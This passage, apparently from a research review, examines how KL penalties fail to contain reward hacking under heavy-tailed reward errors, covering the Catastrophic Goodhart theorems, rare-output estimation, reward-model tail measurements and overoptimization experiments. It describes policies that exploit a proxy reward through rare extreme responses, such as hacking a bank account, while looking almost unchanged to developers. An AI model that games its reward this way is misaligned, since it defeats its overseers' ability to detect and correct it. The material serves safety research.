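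How much the method helps with rare outputs depends on where in the response the two models assign different probabilities. For example, the output with a share of one in 10,000 and a log density ratio of 1,000 might begin with a token that the policy never uses otherwise. If the whole difference in probability lies in this first token, the method includes all 0.1 nats in its estimate for every sample, even if the token never appears.

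But suppose the difference is spread evenly over 100 tokens, at 10 nats each. The exact calculation at the first position contributes only about 0.0009 nats. The other 99 positions are in a text that the policy writes only once in 10,000 responses, so the method can measure the divergence there only when it samples that text. In a typical sample, it misses more than 99 percent of the KL. Amini and colleagues' method removes the noise from sampling each next token, but not the noise from sampling the text before it.

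Small samples can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. *REVO* (2026), a method for training one model to imitate another, estimates how much the KL signal varies by drawing several candidate tokens at each position. When one token is much more likely than the rest, all the candidates may be the same, which makes the estimated variance zero even if the true variance is not.

### Measuring rare outputs directly

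A developer can try to estimate the probability of a rare behavior before and after fine-tuning instead of inferring it from the KL. But Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if a probability is well below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no examples. A developer who sees none in 10,000 responses cannot tell whether the probability is one in a million or one in a trillion.

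Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs rather than rare samples. They fed random text to small models that always chose the most likely next token, and estimated how often a given token would be chosen. They used about four billion runs per model and type of text to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 runs.

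Their most successful approach was importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution that produces the rare event more often. To correct for this, it weights each example by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) finds that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often fails to find a single example, so the estimate is zero. An alternative that extrapolates from the model's internal activity avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability.

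Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to responses to a fixed prompt, which is closer to the setting where a KL penalty applies. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by training their altered model. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, 95 percent of their estimates fell within an average factor of about 16 of the true value.

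Importance sampling can also fail if the altered model has learned only some of the ways to produce the behavior. It will then rarely sample the others, even though they may account for most of the behavior's probability in the original model. Yang and colleagues warn that the samples can look consistent in this case while the estimate is badly wrong. KL estimates have the same problem, since the sample is missing the responses that matter most.

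Jones and colleagues tried to forecast rare behavior from ordinary evaluations. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would produce the harmful output. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of queries grew predictably as the set got larger, so they could fit a curve to the ten highest and extrapolate. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of their tests on misuse. They did not test forecasts for sets more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set, and they assumed that future queries would resemble the ones they had tested.

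These methods give a developer much more specific information than an average KL. If a harmful behavior had a probability of one in a million before fine-tuning and one in 10,000 after, accurate estimates of both probabilities would reveal the change, while the KL might rise by less than 0.0004 nats. But someone has to decide which behavior to look for and write a test that recognizes it. The event bound also covers behaviors that nobody has thought of, but the limits it gives in the table are loose.

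## How heavy-tailed reward errors escape a KL limit

A small KL divergence limits how much a score's average can rise only if extreme scores are rare enough under the base model. If the score is heavy-tailed, its average can rise by any amount under any KL limit above zero. Kwa and colleagues prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and apply it to training on a faulty proxy reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In catastrophic Goodhart, the proxy reward becomes enormous while true utility ends up no higher than under the base model.

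Let q(t) be the probability that the base model gives a response with a reward above t. The reward is heavy-tailed if q(t) falls more slowly than every exponential, or equivalently if ln(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t. A policy that gives only responses with rewards above t, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of ln(1/q(t)) from the base model. So when the tail is heavy, the divergence needed to get rewards above t grows more slowly than t.

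### Raising an average with almost no divergence

Theorem 1 in the paper starts from any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. However high a target M and however small a limit ε one picks, some other distribution has an average above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε. The proof constructs one:

1. Choose a number c and a threshold t greater than c. Multiply the probability of every reward above t by the same factor, so that these rewards have a total probability of c/t. Scale down the probabilities of all other rewards in proportion.
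2. Rewards above t average more than t, while the rest average at most μ, the original average. Moving probability from the lower group to the upper one therefore raises the average by at least (c/t − q(t)) · (t − μ). As t grows, this approaches c, because t · q(t) goes to zero for any distribution with a finite average.
3. Relative probabilities within each group have not changed, so the KL divergence is kl(c/t, q(t)), the smallest value the event bound allows. It is at most (c/t) · ln(1/q(t)).
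4. If the tail is heavy, ln(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. To reach the target M, choose c greater than M − μ and make t large enough.

If the tail is exponential, with q(t) = exp(−at) for some a, the bound in step 3 equals ac at every threshold, so it does not approach zero.

For example, suppose the base model's rewards are all at least 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³. The table shows the construction for this distribution and two others with lighter tails, all with c = 10.

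| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL if q(t) = 1/t³ | KL if q(t) = exp(−√t) | KL if q(t) = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 0.67 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 0.26 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 0.09 nats | 9.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 0.01 nats | 10.00 nats |

With the power law, the average reward rises by about 15 in every row. (The gain is 15 rather than 10 because rewards above t average 1.5t.) Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 makes the extreme responses 1,000 times rarer under the new policy, but each one scores about 1,000 times as much. The gain therefore stays the same while the KL falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats.

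With the exponential tail, the gain is 10 and the KL stays near 10 nats. A higher threshold still makes extreme responses a smaller share of the total, but their log density ratio grows almost in proportion, so the two effects roughly cancel. Exponential tilting raises the average of this distribution with the least KL, and even tilting needs 7.6 nats for a gain of 10.

The middle distribution has θ = 1/2 in the classification that Zhang and colleagues use. Its tail is much lighter than any power law's, and its average, variance and all higher moments are finite. The KL still goes to zero, so the theorem doesn't require infinite variance.

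The gain can even grow as the threshold t increases. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution whose tail also falls like 1/t³, raising the probability of rewards above t to 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. Applying the same choice to the power-law example gives a gain of 15 at 0.0024 nats when t is 100,000, and a gain of 150 at 0.0000005 nats when t is ten billion. As t increases further, the average reward grows without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero.

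Researchers in finance had already run into the same problem. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) considered a decision-maker who doubts a model of future losses and calculates the worst expected loss among all models within a given divergence of it. They found that if the original model is heavy-tailed, every KL limit above zero allows models with an infinite expected loss.

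In the power-law example, a distribution that exceeds t with probability 1/t has an infinite average, yet its KL divergence from the base distribution is only 0.9 nats. A policy that draws its reward from this distribution with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise copies the base model still has an infinite average reward, but its KL divergence is at most 0.0009 nats.

### From rewards to responses

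Theorem 1 is about the distribution of a single number, but a language model picks tokens. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models using two facts about ordinary text generation. Choosing a token always appends it to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. The theorem as stated does not cover an agent that trades shares or searches the web, since such an agent also receives results it did not choose.

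The proof applies the construction to whole responses. It multiplies the probability of every response with a reward above t by one factor and the probability of every other response by another. Responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule the KL between the two distributions over responses equals the KL between the two distributions over rewards.

A policy has to produce this distribution one token at a time. The new policy sets each next token's probability to how often that token comes next in the desired distribution, among responses that begin with the same text. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives exactly the desired probability of the whole response.

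In the power-law example with a threshold of 1,000, responses above the threshold become ten million times as likely. Suppose an opening word raises the base model's chance of finishing above the threshold from one in a billion to one in a million. The new policy would choose that word about 11 times as often as the base model does. Calculating such chances exactly would be infeasible for a real model. The theorem also does not imply that a neural network of any given size could represent the resulting policy.

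The limit in Theorem 3 is stated for the divergence at individual tokens, but the proof establishes it for the whole response, so the result applies directly to the average KL as this report uses the term. The theorem needs a heavy tail on only one training prompt. If that prompt comes up once in 1,000 times, the average reward on it must rise by 1,000 times the target increase in overall average reward, which a heavy tail allows at an arbitrarily small divergence.

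No real language model has a strictly heavy-tailed reward. Its vocabulary and maximum response length are finite, so there are finitely many responses and the reward has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it can take sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The KL needed for a given gain then cannot get arbitrarily close to zero, but it may still be very small. In the power-law example, the power law only has to hold slightly past a reward of one million to allow a gain of at least 10 at a KL of 0.0003 nats.

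### What happens to true utility

Corollary 1 combines Theorem 3 with Theorem 2's limit on light-tailed quantities. If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence whose average true utility is no higher than about the base model's. The result requires no assumption about how the errors relate to true utility.

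In the power-law example with a threshold of one million, average proxy reward rises by 15, or about 17 times its standard deviation under the base model. If true utility is sub-Gaussian with scale σ_V, its average can change by at most 0.024σ_V at the same divergence.

Nearly all the policy's behavior stays the same. In this example, 99,999 responses in 100,000 come from the base model's usual distribution, and one in 100,000 has a proxy reward above one million. The online post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), which preceded the paper, notes that someone who saw only the policy's responses might struggle to tell it from the base model. The post gives the example of an agent trained to maximize its expected wealth. The best policy by that measure might include a tiny chance of hacking the agent's bank account or causing hyperinflation, and neither would benefit its operators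 much.

The post argues that catastrophic Goodhart is a different problem from a model hiding its goals until it can seize power, because it doesn't require the model to have hidden goals or be aware of its own situation. The two might be confused because both can involve rare, extreme actions.

If true utility is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence no longer keeps its average near the original value. Asked in the post's comments what would happen to utility in this case, one author replied, "It could be anything". For example, if very bad responses follow a power law, a policy could make a few of them slightly more common and do the same for a few responses with extreme errors. Average proxy reward could then go to infinity and average true utility to minus infinity, with the divergence still close to zero. How good such a policy is depends mostly on what the responses with extreme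 errors are like.

### Existence and training

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the penalized objective has no maximum. For any penalty strength β, some policy has a KL divergence below 1 nat and an arbitrarily high expected reward, so the penalty, which is less than β, makes no practical difference. Without a best policy to converge to, an optimizer could change the policy in many ways. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing than KL is to shrink to zero. If both grow, true utility might grow too.

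They describe two other ways of using KL for which they expect a worse result. One is to maximize S(expected U) − KL, where S is a function that levels off, say at 1. With a heavy tail, this objective can get arbitrarily close to 1, but only if the divergence is near zero. If true utility is light-tailed, its average under every nearly optimal policy is therefore no better than about the base model's. This is a stronger conclusion than the existence of one bad policy. The argument holds when S is applied to the *average* reward. Applying S to each response's reward before averaging would remove the heavy tail.

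The other is a fixed KL budget, such as the target Ziegler and colleagues used. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme the hacks are. They argue that once hacks score very highly, the policy loses little proxy reward by letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall.

Suppose the quality of ordinary responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and hacks score one million and have a base probability of one in 10^18. Under a KL limit of 0.1 nats, a policy that only improved quality could raise it by 0.45. The policy with the highest proxy reward hacks in about 0.3 percent of responses and raises quality by about 0.00004. It uses almost all of the allowed divergence this way because each additional nat adds far more proxy reward through hacking than through better quality.

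Training might still fail to find that policy, since it would probably have to sample some of the extreme responses to learn them. A commenter on the 2024 post pointed out that developers could then spot such extreme rewards.

One author accepted the criticism and revised a claim to say that detection was difficult rather than impossible. The author still worried about future training methods that might optimize behavior in situations the model never encounters in training, or that developers might be unable to inspect.

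### When light-tailed errors do no lasting harm

Theorem 4 shows that if the reward error X is light-tailed and independent of true utility V, stronger optimization keeps improving true utility. It considers the policy that maximizes the expected value of U − β · KL, where U is the reward being optimized. As β shrinks toward zero, the average of V under that policy grows without limit, provided V itself has no upper limit. The printed theorem omits the independence requirement, but the paper includes it in its discussion.

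The optimal policy is an exponential tilting of the base model by the factor exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the base model, their joint distribution is a product of one factor for V and one for X, and it remains a product after tilting. True utility V therefore has the same distribution as if developers had trained on V alone with the same β, and its average rises as β falls.

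The errors still make training less efficient. Suppose V and X both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.5, the average of each rises by 2, and the KL divergence is 4 nats. Training on V alone would raise V by the same amount at 2 nats, so half of the divergence comes from increasing the error.

The proof needs a stronger condition than light tails in the paper's sense. For the optimal policy to exist at every β > 0, the averages of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β) must be finite at each β. This holds for normal distributions and bounded variables, but not for exponential distributions. If V or X exceeds t with probability exp(−t), the corresponding average is infinite when β ≤ 1, and the penalized objective has no maximum, as with a heavy tail.

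If the error is not independent of true utility V, training on the proxy can produce a terrible result even when both follow bell curves. For example, suppose the error is always −2V. The error is light-tailed, but the proxy U equals −V, so training on it makes true utility as low as it can.

### Selecting responses above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues also study an optimizer without a KL penalty or budget. It keeps only responses with a proxy reward of at least t, in their original proportions, and then raises t. Picking the best of a very large number of samples has a similar effect. The tails of the reward error matter here too, although the KL divergence is large.

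Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite average, and that X is subexponential, which is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one draw almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The theorem also assumes that V's tail is lighter than X's by a factor that grows faster than t. Under these conditions, the average of V among the selected responses approaches the base model's average as t goes to infinity.

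Suppose V follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error X is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. To score above 1,000, an ordinary response with V = 0 needs an error above 1,000, and an excellent one with V = 3 needs an error above 997. Errors above 997 are only 0.9 percent more common than errors above 1,000, so selecting for high scores hardly favors the excellent response.

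The average of V is about 1.3 among responses that score at least 3, but it falls to 0.3 at a threshold of 10, 0.03 at 100 and 0.003 at 1,000. At a threshold of 1,000, the selected distribution has a KL divergence of about 21 nats from the base model, almost all of which results from selecting for large errors. Catastrophic Goodhart can therefore happen at a high KL divergence as well as at one close to zero.

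When V and X both follow bell curves, large values become rare so quickly that a high total most often comes from moderately high values of both. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an earlier post on these selection results, explains that on a bell curve, fewer than 1 percent of values at least four standard deviations above the average are also at least five above it. If the two curves have equal width, responses with a total of 10 have an average V of 5. The post also notes that if true utility has the much heavier tail, the result of Theorem 5 is reversed, so selection increases utility without changing the average error.

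Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. V and X must again be independent, and the probability that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the probability that it exceeds t, must go to zero as t grows. If V also has a finite average and no upper limit, the average of V among selected responses goes to infinity.

The proof compares responses with V below some number k to responses with V above k + 1. The better responses can reach the threshold with an error at least 1 smaller. As the threshold rises, errors large enough for the worse responses become vanishingly rare compared with errors large enough for the better ones. The share of selected responses with V below k therefore approaches zero for every k.

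An exponential error is too heavy-tailed for Theorem 6, because each additional unit of error is rarer by the same factor. If the error X exceeds t with probability exp(−t) and the utility V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, raising the selection threshold increases the average of V from 0 toward a limit of 1.

### Why unbiased errors are not enough

The favorable results all require the error to be independent of utility, which is hard to believe of a real reward model. The 2023 post acknowledges this, noting that complicated plans may have larger effects on the world and also be harder to judge. In a review of the post, one reader objected that a proxy usually works in the ordinary situations that led people to choose it and breaks down elsewhere. Such an error depends on the situation, so it is not random noise added to utility. For instance, smiling faces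 are a good sign of happy people unless the world contains far more images of people than actual people.

Light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of true utility are not enough without independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true utility follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. When true utility lies between −1 and 1, the error follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 2. Outside that range, the error is zero.

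A response can then score at least 8 in two ways. Its utility can be at least 8, which has a probability of about 6 in 10^16, or it can be an ordinary response with a large error, which has a probability of about 4 in 100,000. Nearly all the selected responses are therefore ordinary ones with large errors.

As the threshold rises, the average of V goes to 1, not to 0 as the paper says, because among ordinary responses those with V close to 1 need the smallest error to reach it. Either way, the average stays bounded. If the error had the same bell-curve distribution at every level of utility, Theorem 6 would apply and the average would go to infinity. So here, making the reward *more* accurate for the best responses makes the outcome of strong optimization worse. Optimization would have selected the best responses partly because their reward was sometimes too high, and without those errors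 they lose to ordinary responses whose reward is too high.

Unbiased errors can also make optimization harmful. Suppose that positive and negative utilities are equally likely, and that values further from zero are exponentially rarer in both directions. The reward model scores good responses correctly. It gives a bad response with utility v a score of v² half the time, and otherwise a score low enough to make the average v. For example, a response with utility −10 gets a score of either 100 or −120, with equal probability.

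A response can score at least 100 in two ways. It can have a utility of at least 100, which has a probability of about 2 in 10^44, or it can have a utility of −10 or lower and a lucky score, which has a probability of about one in 90,000. The responses that score at least 100 therefore have an average utility of about −11, and this average keeps falling as the score threshold rises. The error is heavy-tailed across all responses, even though it is bounded at each level of utility.

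El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the error affects which form occurs. Theorem 5 describes the weak form, since selection leaves utility at its starting value. The last example, whose evaluator is right on average about every kind of response, is a case of the strong form.

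## Whether real reward models and training runs show the effect

A nearly unchanged policy can have a very high average reward only if the reward is heavy-tailed, so whether this can happen in practice depends on the tails of real reward models. Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the reward rather than that of the reward error, which is hard to measure because it requires knowing the true utility of every response. If the reward is light-tailed, the error very likely is too. The exception would be if the error and the utility were both heavy-tailed but canceled at the extremes, which they consider possible but unusual.

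### Sampling from two reward models

The researchers tested two open reward models that had done reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark: a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. (The paper's text and figures differ on which models scored these. The figures show Pythia and Starling.) They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored them with Starling. The Llama texts are the better test because the theorem is about responses drawn from the base model, and no developer starts from a model that writes random tokens.

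They judged the tails mainly from three kinds of plot:

- A normal probability plot compares the sorted rewards with the values a bell curve would give. Points that curve upward at the right end indicate a heavier tail than a bell curve's.
- An exponential probability plot makes the same comparison with an exponential distribution, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails. If the tail is heavy, the slope keeps increasing.
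- The Hill estimator averages the logarithm of how far the largest values exceed a cutoff. For a power law, it settles on a stable value as the cutoff changes. If the probability of exceeding t falls like 1/t³, that value is 1/3.

Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked light-tailed. They were roughly normal with a longer tail on the low side, the exponential plot bent downward, and the Hill estimate never stabilized. Pythia's scores for random tokens were also approximately normal.

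Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They were heavier-tailed than a bell curve, and the exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range, which for a true power law would mean a tail falling like 1/t⁵. But the estimator also gives about 0.13 for the top 1 percent of draws from a standard bell curve and 0.21 for the top 5 percent, so a value of 0.20 can't distinguish a heavy tail from a light one. Kwa and colleagues regard it as consistent with a light tail.

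Samples of this size also contain almost no information about much rarer responses. In the earlier power-law example, the policy that gained 15 points of average reward with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats relied on responses with a base probability of one in 10^18.

A real reward model can receive only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and can only approximate a heavy-tailed distribution. This limits how much the average reward can rise for a given KL divergence. If rewards span b points, raising the average by g points requires a total variation distance of at least g/b and therefore, by Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at least 2(g/b)² nats. For a gain of 10 points, this lower bound is 0.02 nats if rewards span 100 points and 0.0000000002 nats if they span a million. The divergence actually required is far above the bound when high-scoring responses are rare. In *Catastrophic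 Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the highest rewards found for models of roughly 0.5 and 7 billion parameters were below 100.

### Searching for high-scoring strings

Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that gets past a model's safeguards. The algorithm repeatedly uses gradients to find promising token substitutions and tries some of them. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on strings of 133 tokens.

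The best string scored 2.24, while Llama's ordinary responses averaged −0.33. The gain is small for a string so improbable that making it 1 percent of responses would require about 13 nats of KL divergence. The theorem's construction would work only if high-scoring responses had much higher scores, much higher base probabilities, or both.

This search doesn't rule out a heavy tail. There are more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, and the paper acknowledges that a stronger optimizer might find higher-scoring ones. The search also maximized reward without considering how likely the base model was to write the string. A policy limited to a small KL divergence would often gain more from a string with a somewhat lower score but a far higher base probability.

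### Later measurements

Later papers on selecting responses also report tails that look like a bell curve's. *BEACON* (2025) plots scores from a Nemotron reward model and finds roughly normal distributions for both correct and incorrect answers when all the questions are pooled. Pooling can hide differences between questions, and some individual questions had a scatter of low scores. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines individual cases from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using a Skywork reward model to score answers written by Llama-3.2-1B. In nine further cases added to check an earlier result, the top 20 percent of scores closely fitted the tail of a bell curve, even though the rest of the distribution was often skewed or had several peaks. But the top 20 percent of a bell curve begins less than one standard deviation above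 the average, so a good fit there is little evidence about one-in-a-million responses.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every token in the vocabulary as a response to the same prompt and found a long right tail for every reward model tested. This doesn't establish that the tails are heavy in the theorem's sense, since an exponential distribution also has a long right tail but isn't heavy-tailed. The paper also counts every token equally, whereas the theorem weights each response by its probability under the base model.

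Reward tails may also differ between prompts, and the theorem applies if even one prompt has a heavy tail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a selection method that applies the Hill estimator to each prompt's rewards and chooses more cautiously when the tail seems heavy. In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, it outperformed methods that used the same level of caution on every prompt. This is some indirect evidence that tails vary, though the Hill estimator can be unreliable.

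None of these measurements covers agents that act over many steps and receive open-ended scores, such as profit. The 2024 post argues, without measuring them, that heavy tails are much more likely in such tasks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and agents trained in simulated worlds have exploited bugs in the physics to produce values thousands of times larger than normal. If a person or another model rates the agent on an unbounded scale, the agent might manipulate the rater into giving it an enormous score.

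### Tests with heavy-tailed errors added

Since the rewards they measured looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues added heavy-tailed errors artificially to see what would happen.

The first test simulated best-of-N sampling without a language model. The simulation drew a true utility V and an independent error X for each of N responses, selected the response with the highest V + X, and recorded its utility. N increased from 1 to 65,536, and the simulation ran 100 trials. Utility had a standard deviation of 2 and the error had one of 1 (except when it followed a Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite), so most of the variation in ordinary scores came from utility.

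| Distribution of the error | Average utility of the selected response as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises throughout |
| Lognormal or Student's t, five of six cases | Rises, then starts to fall at an N of about 100 to 1,000 |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, when utility also has a fairly heavy tail | Peaks much later |
| Lévy, with an extremely heavy tail | Never rises much above zero |

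(The paper puts the late peak at about 100,000, which is above the largest N it tested, so one of the two figures must be slightly off.)

These results are consistent with the theorems about selecting responses above a threshold, but they don't test the more surprising claim about very small divergences, because the policy is already far from the base distribution when the decline starts. Picking the best of 100 responses gives a KL divergence of 3.6 nats from the base distribution, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9 nats.

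*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ran similar simulations with more error distributions, a bounded utility and N up to 512. Student's t distributions have heavy tails that get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, utility rose and then fell. With 30 degrees of freedom, utility was still rising at N = 512, even though the theory implies that it must eventually return to the starting average. Best-of-N depends mainly on the top 1/N of scores, so an experiment with N = 512 can't reveal a problem confined to the top one in a million scores. The paper proves that no finite set of responses can guarantee continued improvement at a larger N.

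In their other test, Kwa and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as true utility, then added a heavy-tailed error based on how many times the response contained the word "the" to get the proxy reward. The program adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a target of 0.5, and responses had at most 256 tokens.

Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later its responses contained a very large number of them, and the proxy reward passed one billion. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so the reward was at least 3.9 million points per "the", and the bonus must have grown much faster than the count. According to the paper, the result depends on the training settings, and clipping the reward would have prevented it.

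The paper doesn't specify whether its KL target is per response or per token, and the experiment's relevance to small divergences depends on which it is. Suppose the base model has a one in 10^50 chance of writing a response full of "the". If the target was 0.5 nats per response and training kept to it, the event bound would limit such responses to about 0.5 percent. If it was 0.5 nats per token, a 256-token response could have a divergence of 128 nats, which is enough for the policy to write such a response every time. The experiment therefore shows that a KL target can fail to stop reward hacking, but not that a policy can hack the reward while its behavior stays almost the same.

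Heavy-tailed noise doesn't always make true reward decline. Zhang and colleagues also had to create heavy tails artificially. In one experiment, they added Weibull noise to a reward model's output, and true reward kept rising with proxy reward at every noise level they tested. These runs used penalties from the Rényi family, which generalizes KL divergence, and the result holds only over the range of rewards they reached.

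### Whether developers would notice

One reader objected in the comments on the 2024 post that developers could catch responses with extreme rewards when the policy first samples them in training. A person checking a small sample might miss these responses if they were very rare. But a reward large enough to change the policy despite its rarity should be an outlier, so a program could flag it automatically.

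This is a strong objection for current training methods. In the power-law example with a threshold of one million, one response in 100,000 scores above a million, while the base model's average is 1.5. Developers who logged the highest reward in each batch would see the problem the first time such a response appeared. The developers of the Pythia run would have noticed a reward of one billion even more easily.

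The one exception the reader thought of was that a model might learn to maximize whatever its reward signal is, work out how the reward is calculated, and then take a high-reward action it had never taken in training. The reader considered this much more specific and speculative than the original claim.

The author who accepted the reader's criticism said it might not apply to some future training methods. For example, an agent could imagine situations internally and learn from them, leaving no complete response for a developer to inspect. The author had no particular sense that the field was moving in this direction.

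Outlier checks would also be less useful if true utility were heavy-tailed. In a trading simulator, an enormous profit could come from a bug or from an excellent trade, and the size of the reward alone wouldn't be enough to tell which.

Another reader expected both error and utility to be extremely heavy-tailed, perhaps equally so, and concluded that almost any outcome was then possible. The author expected errors to have the heavier tail by default, arguing that Goodhart's law is common in practice and that most metrics work only because people notice and improve them when they stop tracking what matters. The author allowed that errors might be smaller than utility if the reward model were as capable as the policy and developers kept updating it with new data. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether anyone corrects the reward during training, which the theorem doesn't cover because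 it assumes a fixed reward.

### Overoptimization with light tails

Reward hacking was well documented before anyone measured these tails. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against small reward models and found that true reward fell once the KL divergence grew too large. That fall is hard to reconcile with the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, because their Theorem 4 implies that stronger optimization keeps raising true utility when errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

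They think the explanation is that errors are not independent of utility. The responses whose rewards are most inflated may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. For example, a reward model might overvalue confident language, and a policy that exploits this would make more confident false statements. Training for a higher error would then directly reduce utility, even if the error's tail were light. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

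Two papers from October 2026 support the idea that dependence is enough. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) used a dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems came from mathematics and programming, so a program could check the answers. Six reward models scored the responses. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

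In that case, best-of-N can get worse even when all the scores follow bell curves. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 · ln n), where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. If wrong answers have the lower average but the larger σ, the best wrong answer eventually catches up with the best correct one. Setting the two expressions equal gives an estimate of when this happens:

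n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones. Suppose that correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 responses. If it is 1.5, the crossover comes at about seven. In terms of KL divergence, these are at most 7.0 and 1.1 nats from the base model.

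Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for utilities that can take many values. If errors are normally distributed with a spread that depends on the response's true utility, then as N grows, the utility of the highest-scoring of N responses approaches the level where errors have the largest spread. If that level is low, selecting the highest score eventually does worse than picking at random. In one simulation where selection eventually reduced utility, the reward's ranking accuracy was 83 percent, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem.

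However, they found few such failures in practice. Across 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, the few failures all occurred in code generation. In another experiment, they generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics datasets and scored them with four reward models. Accuracy never clearly declined when the reward model saw both the question and the answer. When they removed the question, one reward model's accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. The decline was no longer significant when they put a placeholder where the question had been, so it seems to have depended on the unusual input format.

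Yano and colleagues observed declines more often, particularly with one of their six reward models. This may be partly because they could select from thousands of responses rather than 32. Both papers study tasks with checkable answers, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

### The same divergence with different true reward

If dependence between error and utility causes overoptimization, the result should depend on which responses training favors as well as on how far it moves the policy. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, adding a KL penalty made little difference to the true reward reached at a given KL divergence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from changing the penalty's reference model.

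The models in this experiment were trained to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model, called the gold model, supplied the preferences for training a smaller proxy reward model and later evaluated the results. In some runs, the KL penalty always measured divergence from the initial model. In others, this reference was periodically replaced with the current policy, which reset the penalty to zero.

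In theory, these reference resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β). If training reaches this policy and then resets the reference to it, the next round multiplies by exp(U/β) again. After i rounds the factor is exp(iU/β), the same as under a single penalty of strength β/i.

In experiments with Pythia 1B, resets gave higher gold scores at the same KL divergence from the initial model than any fixed penalty strength tested. They also did better than gradually weakening the penalty. Two policies can therefore be equally far from the base model in KL but have different true rewards. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

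| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

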